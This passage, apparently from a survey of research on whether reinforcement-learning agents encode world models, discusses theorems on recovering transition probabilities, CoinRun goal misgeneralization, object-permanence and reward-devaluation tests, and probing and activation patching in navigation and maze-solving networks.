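At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that any other method would have the same limitation. If the goal is to be in s′ at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action makes s′ most likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions' chances of reaching s′ are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. So an agent can be optimal for one-step goals without encoding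 anything about how large the probabilities are.

### Recovering one probability

Take the coin out of the corridor and put a slippery patch on square 5. Stepping right from there takes the agent to square 6 with probability 0.35, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. A researcher who doesn't know this probability starts the agent on square 3, chooses a whole number k, and gives it a compound goal with two alternatives:

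- step right first, then make 20 attempts at the slippery step and succeed at most k times;
- step left first, then make 20 attempts and succeed more than k times.

After each success the agent walks back to square 5 for the next attempt. It has no control over how many attempts succeed, so its only real decision is the first step, which commits it to one of the two bets. The first step is one subgoal and each attempt adds two (making the attempt and getting the required result), for a depth of 41.

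| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | left |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | left |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | right |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | right |

As the researcher raises k, a perfect agent switches from left to right at k = 7, the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives (7 − 0.5)/20 = 0.325. Their proof of the error bound uses 7/20 instead, which happens to be exactly right here. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition model.

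An imperfect agent can take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better bet's. The ratio of the two chances is 0.71 at k = 6 and 0.66 at k = 7, both below 0.8, so an agent with δ = 0.2 still has to switch at 7. An agent with δ = 0.4 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be anything from 0.275 to 0.375.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the recovery still worked. Each agent had learned an explicit transition model and planned with it. The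 procedure had no access to that model, so the test was fair, but it isn't evidence that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Random policies and partial observation

The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

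A policy that chooses at random can hedge between the two bets. With δ = 0.2, it has to favour the better bet only when that bet's chance of success is above 0.625. On the slippery patch, it is therefore free to favour either bet at k = 6 and k = 7, so the researcher can no longer locate the switch exactly. At depth 41, the guaranteed maximum error rises from 0.12 to 0.23. Cifuentes also has to assume that δ is below ½, because an agent with δ = ½ could toss a coin for its first step every time and reveal nothing.

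Cifuentes extends the result to partial observation and proves that it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the bets require almost no skill at moving around. With no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 20 attempts, so it only has to know which bet is more likely to win. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. He also suspects that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. We can therefore learn little from this version of the theorem about agents that have to find their way using incomplete information.

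Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the two bets above contain over a million alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Each of his goals has only two, such as succeeding at the next attempt or failing at each of the next s attempts. On the slippery patch, a perfect agent prefers two failures in a row (0.423) to one success (0.35), but prefers one success to three failures in a row (0.275). These two choices place the probability of success between 0.318 and 0.382.

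### Whether a recovered model is stored or used

The theorem concerns the policy as a function from histories and goals to actions. A version of policy C, the lookup table, could list the correct first step for every bet. Querying it would give the same switch at k = 7 and the same estimate of 0.325, although no entry contains a probability. The information lies only in where the entries change from "left" to "right". Two agents that make the same choices always yield the same recovered model, whether they calculate the odds or look up the answers. Richens and colleagues claim to show only that the policy encodes a world model. They do not claim to show that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

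The proofs need only a small number of goals, so a table of memorised answers to them could be small. For the slippery step, 21 entries would be enough, one for each k from 0 to 20. By contrast, a table covering every possible goal would be impossibly large, like Block's machine. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no real network could store an answer to each. Assuming less competence makes the theorem stronger, but it also makes memorised answers a more plausible explanation. If an agent handles a far wider range of goals than the proof uses, memorisation becomes less plausible, but the evidence for a compact mechanism is then the size of that range rather than the theorem.

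Richens and colleagues also conclude that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its actions depend on those activations. This is true only in a loose sense. To answer a question about one bet, a network only has to produce "left" or "right". The probability may be recoverable only by comparing its answers to many questions. If so, a researcher who examined a single run would find no activation that represented it.

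They also argue that experiments that edit activations risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an edited state already assumes that it has the causal model the response is meant to be evidence for. The reasoning would be circular if researchers took the response for granted, but in an actual experiment the agent may well fail to respond as predicted, so the result is informative.

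### Small policies and the assumption of generality

The maze solver, the Sokoban player, the chess network and Beer's agent each perform one task. None accepts instructions to pursue an arbitrary goal, so nobody can offer them the two bets. Some of their environments also violate the theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other, since a bad push in Sokoban can be irreversible and captured chess pieces do not return.

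Policy B shows how little a competent specialist may need to encode. If we treat the coin's position as its goal, B will go to any square we choose. On the slippery patch, it would step right towards the coin whether the step worked nine times in ten or once in ten. Stepping right is the correct move in both cases, and B makes it without any information about the odds.

A specialist may still have a world model. Researchers found a transition model in the Sokoban network by examining the network, rather than deducing it from good play. Other networks predict well on their training task without learning the law behind it. We can't determine from the theorem which of these a given small policy resembles.

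### Predicting the agent in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer who has only watched an agent with a world model could predict its choices in a new environment. They make the generous assumptions that the agent always takes the action its model rates best, that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in training.

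In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common kinds of patient. Two kinds have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 helps both of these, and treatment 0 helps only one. Among the other three kinds, each treatment helps one. All the patients then start taking a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. The training data contain nothing about how the other three kinds would respond to either treatment at that level.

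If treatment 1 helped all three and treatment 0 none, the overall success rates would be 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0. If it were the other way round, the rates would be 40 and 80 per cent. The AI's model could imply either result, or something in between, and still fit everything that happened in training. So the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

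In general, the observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative does better in its worst case than that decision does in its best case. This is easier when the new condition was already common in training. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have seen. The same is true if the agent maximises a substitute for the reward, as the CoinRun agents seem to, and the observer doesn't know how the two are related.

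These limits are compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, whose procedure recovers the transition probabilities of an environment in which the agent is already competent. To predict the agent's choices after someone changes that environment, an observer must also know which variables the agent's model treats as causes of which. Richens and colleagues note that transition probabilities generally don't reveal this for variables that change at the same time. Bellot and colleagues show that experiments can supply some of the missing information, because the range of possible preferences narrows if the observer has also seen the agent in environments where someone deliberately fixed some of the variables that the new environment changes.

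## Behavioural tests: moved goals, hidden objects and devalued rewards

When watching a policy isn't enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, researchers can test it in one. As with the moved coin in the corridor, the test is informative only if understanding would lead to different actions there than a simpler rule would.

Suppose a reward lies under one of three cups. An agent that keeps track of it picks the right cup 90 per cent of the time, allowing for slips, and an agent that guesses picks it a third of the time. Each correct choice multiplies the odds in favour of tracking by 0.9 ÷ ⅓, or 2.7. Five correct choices in a row multiply them by about 143, enough to overcome a fairly strong suspicion that the agent is guessing. But another agent might simply walk to the spot where it last saw the reward. If it also picks the right cup 90 per cent of the time, correct choices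 don't change the odds between it and the tracker, however many trials are run.

### A coin away from the end of the level

The CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* took only the screen's pixels as input and had no recurrence. Their only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. A program generated levels with different obstacles each time, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a few layouts. This variety made them good at running and jumping, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so they could collect it without learning to look for it.

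After these agents ran past moved coins, the researchers trained others with the coin placed at random in some levels. Agents trained with random placement in 2 per cent of levels ran past the coin much less often, and higher percentages reduced the error further.

The score on the moved-coin test can overstate how well an agent seeks the coin, because an agent can collect it in more than half the levels just by heading right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. Their script, which chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right, collected it in 55.5 per cent.

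The remaining gap of 3.6 points is too large to be chance, since random variation over 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may be better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it stays alive to bump into more coins. They also show a level in which it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. Even if every extra coin came from deliberate pursuit, the gain would be only 8 per cent of the coins the script missed.

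However, a script that runs into monsters is a rather weak baseline. The original study's baseline for accidental hits, calculated with an invisible coin, is better. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts. Seeing the coin may therefore have influenced them somewhat, so "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong.

Judging by the script's score, an agent that only heads right would miss fewer than half of the randomly placed coins. In the 2 per cent case, it would therefore lose less than 1 per cent of the available reward in training. That small loss was apparently enough to change the target of most agents' behaviour.

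The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end, which the coin always stood next to, rather than simply to head right. In a test with a permeable wall, the agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so the wall was not its target.

The network has a second output, called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses these estimates to decide which actions to reinforce. The estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. The same training had tied the critic's estimates to the wall and the agent's movements to a direction, so the answer to what the agent was "really" after depends on which output is meant.

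### Rewards that go out of sight

Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when out of view. Psychologists test it in infants, apes and parrots by hiding something desirable and seeing where the subject looks for it. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a video game based on such experiments. The agent moves around a walled arena of 40 × 40 units, collecting rewards such as green balls and avoiding hazards such as lava. Children and adults can play the same levels, so researchers can compare them directly with trained agents. Over 12,000 of the levels test object permanence.

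A single such test shows little. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, give the example of a ball that rolls left and disappears behind a wall. An agent without object permanence might find the ball because training had rewarded it for going forward and then turning left. An agent with object permanence might fail because it took a roundabout route and ran out of time.

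They therefore used several kinds of test:

- In the cup task, which comes from research on primates, the reward drops behind one of several barriers. The agent has to climb a ramp to reach it and can't come back if it chooses the wrong one. There were 359 of these tests.
- In the grid task, the reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. There were 191 of these.
- The chick task comes from experiments on day-old chicks. The reward rolls away, the lights go out, and in the dark the reward turns aside and ends up behind a wall. When the lights come back on, that wall is the only place it could be. There were 36 of these.

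Each task also had control versions with the reward in plain view, for example behind transparent walls or in shallow holes. Suppose an agent reaches the visible reward in 81 per cent of trials but finds a reward hidden in one of three places in only 27 per cent. The agent can usually manage the ramps, but its score with the hidden reward is a third of its score with the visible one, which is what it would get by guessing among the three places.

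Such controls matter more for trained agents than for animals, because a tester can assume that a hungry chick can walk to food but cannot assume the same of an agent. Burden and colleagues examined 68 entrants to an Animal-AI competition on 69 tasks that required only simple fetching, and found success rates from 4 to 99 per cent. Many of these agents would have failed any test of object permanence, but their failure would not have shown whether they lacked it. Voudouris and colleagues reported that the more complex experiments were still too difficult for even the best systems at the time.

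To separate the possible causes of failure, Burden and colleagues modelled an agent's chance of success as a product of factors for seeing the reward, reaching it, remembering it and tracking it while it is hidden. Most of the factors have the form 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand)), which equals one half when the agent's ability matches the task's demand. For example, an agent with a memory ability of 3 seconds gets a memory factor of 0.88 when the reward disappears for 1 second and 0.27 when it disappears for 4. The factors are multiplied because a good memory can't make up for being unable to see. A statistical program estimates all of an agent's abilities together from its passes and failures across many tasks.

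The researchers tested whether this method would detect an agent that only seemed to have object permanence. Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entrants, so one team wrote profiles for 30 imaginary agents and simulated their results. Another team then tried to work out the profiles from the results alone. No network was trained, so the experiment checked the scoring and provided no evidence about real policies.

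The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It did especially well with those that had object permanence but also a specific weakness, such as a tendency to fall into lava. It missed both "fraudsters", which always went to where they had last seen the reward, and gave them the same estimate for object permanence as the agent designed to be perfect.

The rule of going to where the reward was last seen works in the cup and grid tasks and fails only in the chick task, where it leads the agent into lava. But the chick tests made up 36 of the 586 tests with a hidden reward, so an agent that failed all of them and passed the rest would still score 94 per cent. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tests more weight when an agent does well on everything else. This would help, but it requires someone to have already thought of the rule that the chick tests expose.

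An agent that headed for the nearest thing big enough to hide the reward would pass the chick test and fail the cup test. An agent that combined the two rules sensibly might pass every test, and it would then be hard to say what it lacked. Burden and colleagues define object permanence as behaving as though unseen objects continue to exist. On that definition, an agent that passed every possible test would have object permanence, even if it relied on such rules. To deny that, one would have to argue from its mechanism, as Block did.

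Even a genuine pass covers only one part of understanding objects. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) note that people and animals must also pick objects out of a scene and see what they can do with them, and that these abilities work together. They found that existing benchmarks can detect the separate abilities but can't show whether a system has integrated them.

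### Failing without lacking the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) draws on how clinicians handle this distinction. A low score on a memory test may reflect poor memory, poor concentration, a refusal to cooperate or deliberate underperformance, so clinicians look for separate evidence about each.

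In a recognition test with two possible answers to each question, someone who guesses on 50 questions will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer right only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A score that low suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. Similarly, a policy that avoids the correct cup far more often than expected by chance must have information about where the reward is.

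Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish an ability from a disposition, which is what a system does when its abilities are intact. The CoinRun agents' failure looks like one of disposition, because they could run, jump and dodge monsters in levels they had never seen, but used these skills to get to the wrong place.

Armstrong and colleagues provide some further evidence for this. Their method produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person picked the first. After 100,000 more steps of training on that reward, only 0.05 per cent of the original 200 million, the agent's score rose from 59.1 to 71.7 per cent. The agent can hardly have relearned how to run and jump in that time. However, the method is proprietary, the company that owns it ran the test, and the agent still missed many coins.

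*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes a formal way to separate the two kinds of failure and tries it out in a small grid. The method calculates how probable a policy's path would be under two hypotheses. The "agent" hypothesis is that the policy is heading for some square, though not necessarily the one with the reward. The "device" hypothesis is that the policy is an arbitrary set of responses with no target. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean that the path is more probable under that hypothesis.

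| Behaviour outside training | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The first two policies both earn little reward, so reward alone would not distinguish them. The calculation groups the first with the successful policy because both go reliably to a particular place. The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply more widely. Someone has to supply a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

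### Devalued rewards

A rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because pressing has become a habit. Outcome devaluation is the standard test. The rat first learns to press the lever. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the food unappealing, for instance by following it with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food. If the rat presses less than before, it is combining what it knows about the lever with its new attitude to the food. If it presses just as much, it has a habit. Rats often press less when they have had a little training, and just as much when they have had a lot.

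*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding difference in reinforcement learning. A model-based agent has a model of what follows what, and uses it to work out the value of an action when needed. A model-free agent can store the values instead. When the value of one situation changes, the model-based agent only has to correct that part of its model, whereas the model-free agent has to relearn every stored value that depended on it.

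Suppose pressing a lever puts food in a tray, and eating the food one step later earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing is worth 0.9. If the food becomes worthless, an agent with a model can recalculate the value of pressing as 0.9 × 0 = 0 before it presses again. An agent that has stored only the value of pressing will still have it at 0.9. If each new press moves that value a tenth of the way towards 0, it takes seven presses to fall below half its original value. Either kind of agent will eventually stop pressing if it can learn from new outcomes, so experimenters withhold the food during the test and pay most attention to the first few presses.

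Passing the test doesn't establish planning, however. Carvalho and colleagues discuss an intermediate design called the successor representation. For each situation s, it stores a number M(s, s′) for how often, and how soon, each later situation s′ will follow. The value of being in s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

summed over all s′, where R(s′) is the reward in s′. When the food becomes worthless, its R drops to 0 and the value of pressing drops with it, although the agent never simulates a single step. A different change can distinguish this agent from a planner. If both learn separately that the tray no longer opens, a planner can stop pressing at once, whereas the stored numbers in M still lead from the lever to the food.

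The devaluation test is not straightforward to apply to a trained policy, because researchers normally freeze the policy's weights before testing it. A frozen policy never receives the reward, which was only an input to the training algorithm. If researchers made CoinRun's coin worth −10 points, nothing on the screen would change, and the agent would behave exactly as before. This would show only that the agent had no information about the change.

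A fair test therefore needs a way for the new value to reach the policy. The policy might have an input for it, such as a hunger level. A recurrent policy might experience the devalued outcome and carry that experience forward in its activations. Or the researchers might resume training on the outcome, separately from the actions that lead to it, and then freeze the weights again. They should also devalue only one of two outcomes, since a policy that becomes less active overall would otherwise appear to pass. The policy also must not have been trained on the combination of the devalued outcome and the chance to act for it. If it often had a full stomach in training, it may simply have learned not to press when full.

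The CoinRun researchers ran an experiment that comes close to this, using mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, and the keys had no other use. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless, and the agents could see this on the screen. They still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys they had already collected, which the game displayed in the top right corner.

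This looks like a habit of collecting keys, which could also be called a goal of having them, rather than a choice based on what keys are for. The experiment differs from true devaluation because the agent never had a separate chance to learn that spare keys were worthless. It would have had to work this out from the picture, so it might have failed at counting.

### Foraging in an unfamiliar arena

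Most of these tests involve a single choice. ForageWorld, which Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, designed, requires an agent to keep itself alive for thousands of steps. The arena has 96 × 96 squares, of which the agent sees only the 9 × 11 around it. Cows provide food but run out where the agent eats them and return slowly. Lakes provide water, predators attack near the food, and the agent has to sleep. When it dies, it starts again in an arena with a new layout. At each step it receives

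0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)).

This equals 0.5 when all four levels are above half, and falls by 0.2 for each level below half. The formula has no term for exploring or remembering.

The main agent was a recurrent network with 512 units and no built-in model of the arena. A network without recurrence did much worse, so memory mattered. In a new arena, the successful agents first made wide loops out from the starting point and back, each in a different direction. Later they travelled more directly between food patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare this with the way ants, bees and rodents explore.

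They also fitted a statistical model to the agent's choices of which patch to revisit, looking at each choice 50 steps before the agent ate. The agent favoured patches it had visited recently and those where it had seen many cows, and avoided those where it had met predators. Nearby water made no difference. These preferences show that the agent wasn't wandering aimlessly and that past events at a patch affected its later choices. But they don't require the agent to compare future routes. A habit of returning to places with good associations would produce much the same pattern, and a recently visited patch is also likely to be close.

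The researchers then used a simple linear decoder on the network's recurrent activations to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point 50 to 100 steps ahead. The decoder did better than a baseline based on the agent's average movement, which the researchers take as evidence of implicit planning.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the main agent had an extra training objective, to report its current position relative to where it started. When the researchers removed this objective, they could no longer decode positions better than chance, so training for reward alone had not produced decodable position information. Second, the agent trained without this objective did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so it could survive in a small arena without any position information that this decoder could find.

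The other reason is that a linear decoder can predict the agent's future position from its current position, even if the agent has no plan. An agent at the eastern edge of the arena can't go further east, so in 50 steps it will probably be further west. The decoder could be using this pattern, and a comparison with average movement doesn't rule that out. Even if the activations do contain the agent's next destination, that is only one possible future. If the agent planned by forming several possible sequences of actions and evaluating them, the activations would also contain traces of the options it rejected.

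*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a later article on the same project, concedes that planning is very hard to identify from behaviour alone. An agent walking towards food may have planned its route, but it may also be deciding from moment to moment using its memory or following a simple heuristic. Similar doubts apply when a policy improves with extra time to think.

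### Simple rules and simple mechanisms

In the 1890s, when many writers were crediting pets with remarkable reasoning, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. People often shorten this rule, known as Morgan's canon, to "prefer the simpler explanation". It favours explaining behaviour in ForageWorld by heuristics rather than planning, and behaviour in the cup task by going to the last-seen place rather than object permanence.

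The canon is excellent practical advice because it leads testers to look for simple rules and design experiments that would expose them, as the chick task does. It is less reliable as a guide to what is inside a network, because a rule that is simple to describe may not be simple to carry out. A network that follows the rule "go to where you last saw the reward" has to do most of what object permanence requires: recognise the reward, register its position, retain that position while the reward is out of sight and steer towards it.

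The simpler explanation of a policy's behaviour can also be the one that mentions a goal. The numbers in the table of grid policies measure simplicity, since −log p is proportional to the length of the shortest code for recording a path under a given hypothesis. For the policy that goes to the old location, the goal hypothesis gives a code less than half as long as the alternative. But the score depends only on the path, so, like the intentional stance, it can't be used to tell whether the policy is a table of stored moves.

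The rules that training favours need not be the ones people would favour. In another experiment from the CoinRun researchers, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, the agents went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time, over 102 trials. The result depended on which feature this kind of network picks up more easily from pixels. It could not have been predicted from the wording of the two rules, since "find the yellow thing" and "find the line" are about equally simple in English.

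## Decoding and editing internal states in navigation agents

The decoder that predicted the foraging agent's position is an example of a probe, a simple model that researchers train to read one particular fact off a network's activations. They run the finished network through many situations and record its activations h₁, h₂ and so on, along with the fact they are interested in, such as whether the agent has just hit a wall. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe learns weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b for which

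w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

is positive when the fact holds and negative when it doesn't. The probe's score is the share of correct answers it gives in new situations.

### What a probe's score means

A probe's perfect score can be very weak evidence that a policy computes what the probe decodes. Suppose the policy receives the corridor as twenty numbers. Ten encode the coin's square and ten encode the agent's, with a 1 for the occupied square and 0 for the others. A researcher trains a linear probe on policy B's activations to predict whether the coin is to the agent's right, and it is always correct. A linear probe on the twenty input numbers would also always be correct. It can give the coin's number for square i a weight of i and the agent's number for square i a weight of −i. If the coin is on square c and the agent on square p, the weighted sum is c − p, which is positive exactly when the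 coin is to the right. The probe itself does the subtraction, so it would work equally well on the input to policy A, which ignores the coin.

Researchers guard against this with baselines. They train the same kind of probe on the raw input, to see how much the network's processing adds to the score, and on an untrained network with the same design but random weights, to see how much comes from the design alone. Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, so a probe may still be able to read the fact from an untrained network. If the probe does clearly better on the trained network than on both baselines, training has made the fact easier to read.

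Decoding a fact from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Policy A might contain an activation that equals the coin's position but has no connection to the output. A probe would find it, but changing it would never change a move. To test whether a network uses the fact, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the moves change, as in the edit to policy B's coin activation. They can set the new value by hand or copy it from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching.

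Interventions need controls as well, because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will disturb its behaviour. A failed edit is also hard to interpret, since the network may be using another copy of the same information.

### Navigating without sight

Baselines matter less when the input contains little to decode. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses without a camera or a sense of touch. At each step, an agent receives the location of its goal and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it has 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. The policy is a recurrent network with a memory of 3,072 numbers. The agent is rewarded for getting closer to the goal and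 for reaching it, but not for making a map.

In houses outside its training set, the agent reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Its average path efficiency was 62.9 per cent, where 100 per cent is the shortest possible route and a failed trip counts as zero. A simple robot algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46 per cent on the same measure, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall. The trained agent also spends most of its time following walls, but given its higher score, it evidently does more than that.

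This skill depended on training in many houses. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned the shortest routes there and failed completely everywhere else.

The agent has no collision sensor, but a linear probe on its memory identified with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96 per cent accuracy. The current position reading can't reveal a collision without an earlier position to compare it with, so the network had to combine its input with stored information.

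To find out how far back the memory goes, Wijmans and colleagues reset it to zero and let the agent see only its last k observations. With k = 1, the agent almost never succeeded. Performance improved as k rose to about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The agent had not been trained with a truncated memory, which could exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also trained agents with limited memories. Even those with 256 steps of memory did not match the original. This supports the conclusion that long memory helps, but the 1,000-step figure is less certain.

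### Maps decoded from memory

To look for a map in the agent's memory, the researchers trained a second network to draw a floor plan from that memory at the end of a trip, showing the areas free to walk through. The plan covered only places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored it by intersection over union, the area where the drawn and true plans overlap divided by the total area they cover together. The average score was 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when they moved an untrained network along the same paths and decoded its memory.

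Training had therefore changed what the memory retained. But the decoder has learned what houses look like, and it supplies some of what appears in the plans. If the agent has walked along one wall, the decoder often adds a parallel wall to make a corridor. The comparison with an untrained network also doesn't show how well a decoder would do with a plain list of the agent's past positions, all of which must be free floor.

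The same comparison was inconclusive for agents with a depth camera. Plans decoded from a trained sighted agent scored 40.1 per cent, higher than the blind agent's 32.5 (in different test houses) but lower than the 42.9 from an untrained sighted network. On a second measure, which gave equal weight to free and blocked areas, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one, by 61.8 to 53.1. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can often look where it is going instead of remembering, much as Brooks argued.

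### Shortcuts with a borrowed memory

In an experiment published in 1973, Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing his route. Wijmans and colleagues ran a similar test with navigation agents. After one agent had finished a trip, they placed a second agent at the start, gave it a copy of the first agent's final memory and had it make the same trip. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, but in other houses.

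The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 for the first. This comparison slightly favours the second agent, because its average leaves out trips on which the first agent failed. Leaving those trips out of the first agent's average too would raise it to about 66. In a fairer comparison, second agents given the first agent's memory scored 13 points higher than those that started with an empty memory. A memory from an untrained network moved along the same path was no better than an empty one. The first agent's memory was equally useful for the journey back.

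This shows that the memory contains information an agent can use to take shortcuts. It doesn't show that the first agent would have used it that way, since the second agent had special training and in this respect resembles an elaborate probe.

Most of the second agent's improvement seems to come from leaving out the first agent's detours. In 216 of the first agent's trips that the researchers labelled by hand, 62 per cent contained at least one loop that brought it back to roughly where it had been, and the average loop took 101 steps. The second agent also crossed a little floor that the first had never visited, but it stayed close to the first agent's path. Even on trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the two paths were on average only 32 centimetres apart, slightly more than a single step forward. On return trips the distance was 55 centimetres.

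The memory seems to leave out detours. A decoder trained to recover the agent's past positions was off by about one metre for positions 100 steps earlier, compared with 3.2 metres when it received the memory of an unrelated trip. Its errors were larger for positions on detours. If the memory records the route without its loops, that would explain much of the second agent's advantage without assuming that it compares alternative routes. "Map" is still a fair description, since the memory works in both directions and includes some unvisited floor. But Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that it falls short of a cognitive map in the strict sense, which would let an agent reach a goal from any starting point without being told where it was.

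### The choice between cheese and corner

The maze-solving network has no memory and always has the cheese in view, so the interesting question is how the cheese's location affects the network's moves.

The researchers who did the CoinRun experiments had trained fifteen such networks, varying the size of the block at the top right in which the cheese could appear. When that block was one or two squares wide, the trained network never went after cheese elsewhere. Mini and colleagues chose a network trained with a block five squares wide. Reaching the corner would not always have earned the reward in training, so learning to locate the cheese would have helped.

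To study the network's choices, they sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training block and the route to it branched off the route to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy, making nearly two fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese".

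The three distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the branching point to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The network was less likely to choose the cheese when any of these was longer. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Dropping it reduced the accuracy to 75.9 per cent, whereas dropping either of the others reduced it by less than a percentage point. In one maze, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it didn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

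An agent that wanted to reach the cheese quickly would count the steps and ignore the straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, because the straight-line distance from the branching point added only 0.7 points of accuracy and had either no effect or the opposite effect in four of the thirteen networks they compared.

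"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" describes the network as having several goals that depend on context. It would be about as accurate to say that the network has a general pull towards the top right and a pull towards cheese that weakens with distance. Neither description accounts for every maze, since in some the mouse stops away from both the cheese and the top right.

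### Eleven channels and one activation

Mini and colleagues then moved the cheese in a maze editor and watched the 128 channels about halfway through the network. They visually identified eleven whose high values moved with the cheese. Channel 55, for example, has positive values near the cheese and mostly negative values elsewhere.

They tested these channels by activation patching. While the network was solving one maze, they replaced the values in all eleven channels with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. At the branching points of 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's preferred move in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the network uses these channels, mainly for the cheese's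 location, but they also carry other information.

The results were less clear-cut in a second version of the test, in which the researchers averaged the change in move probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
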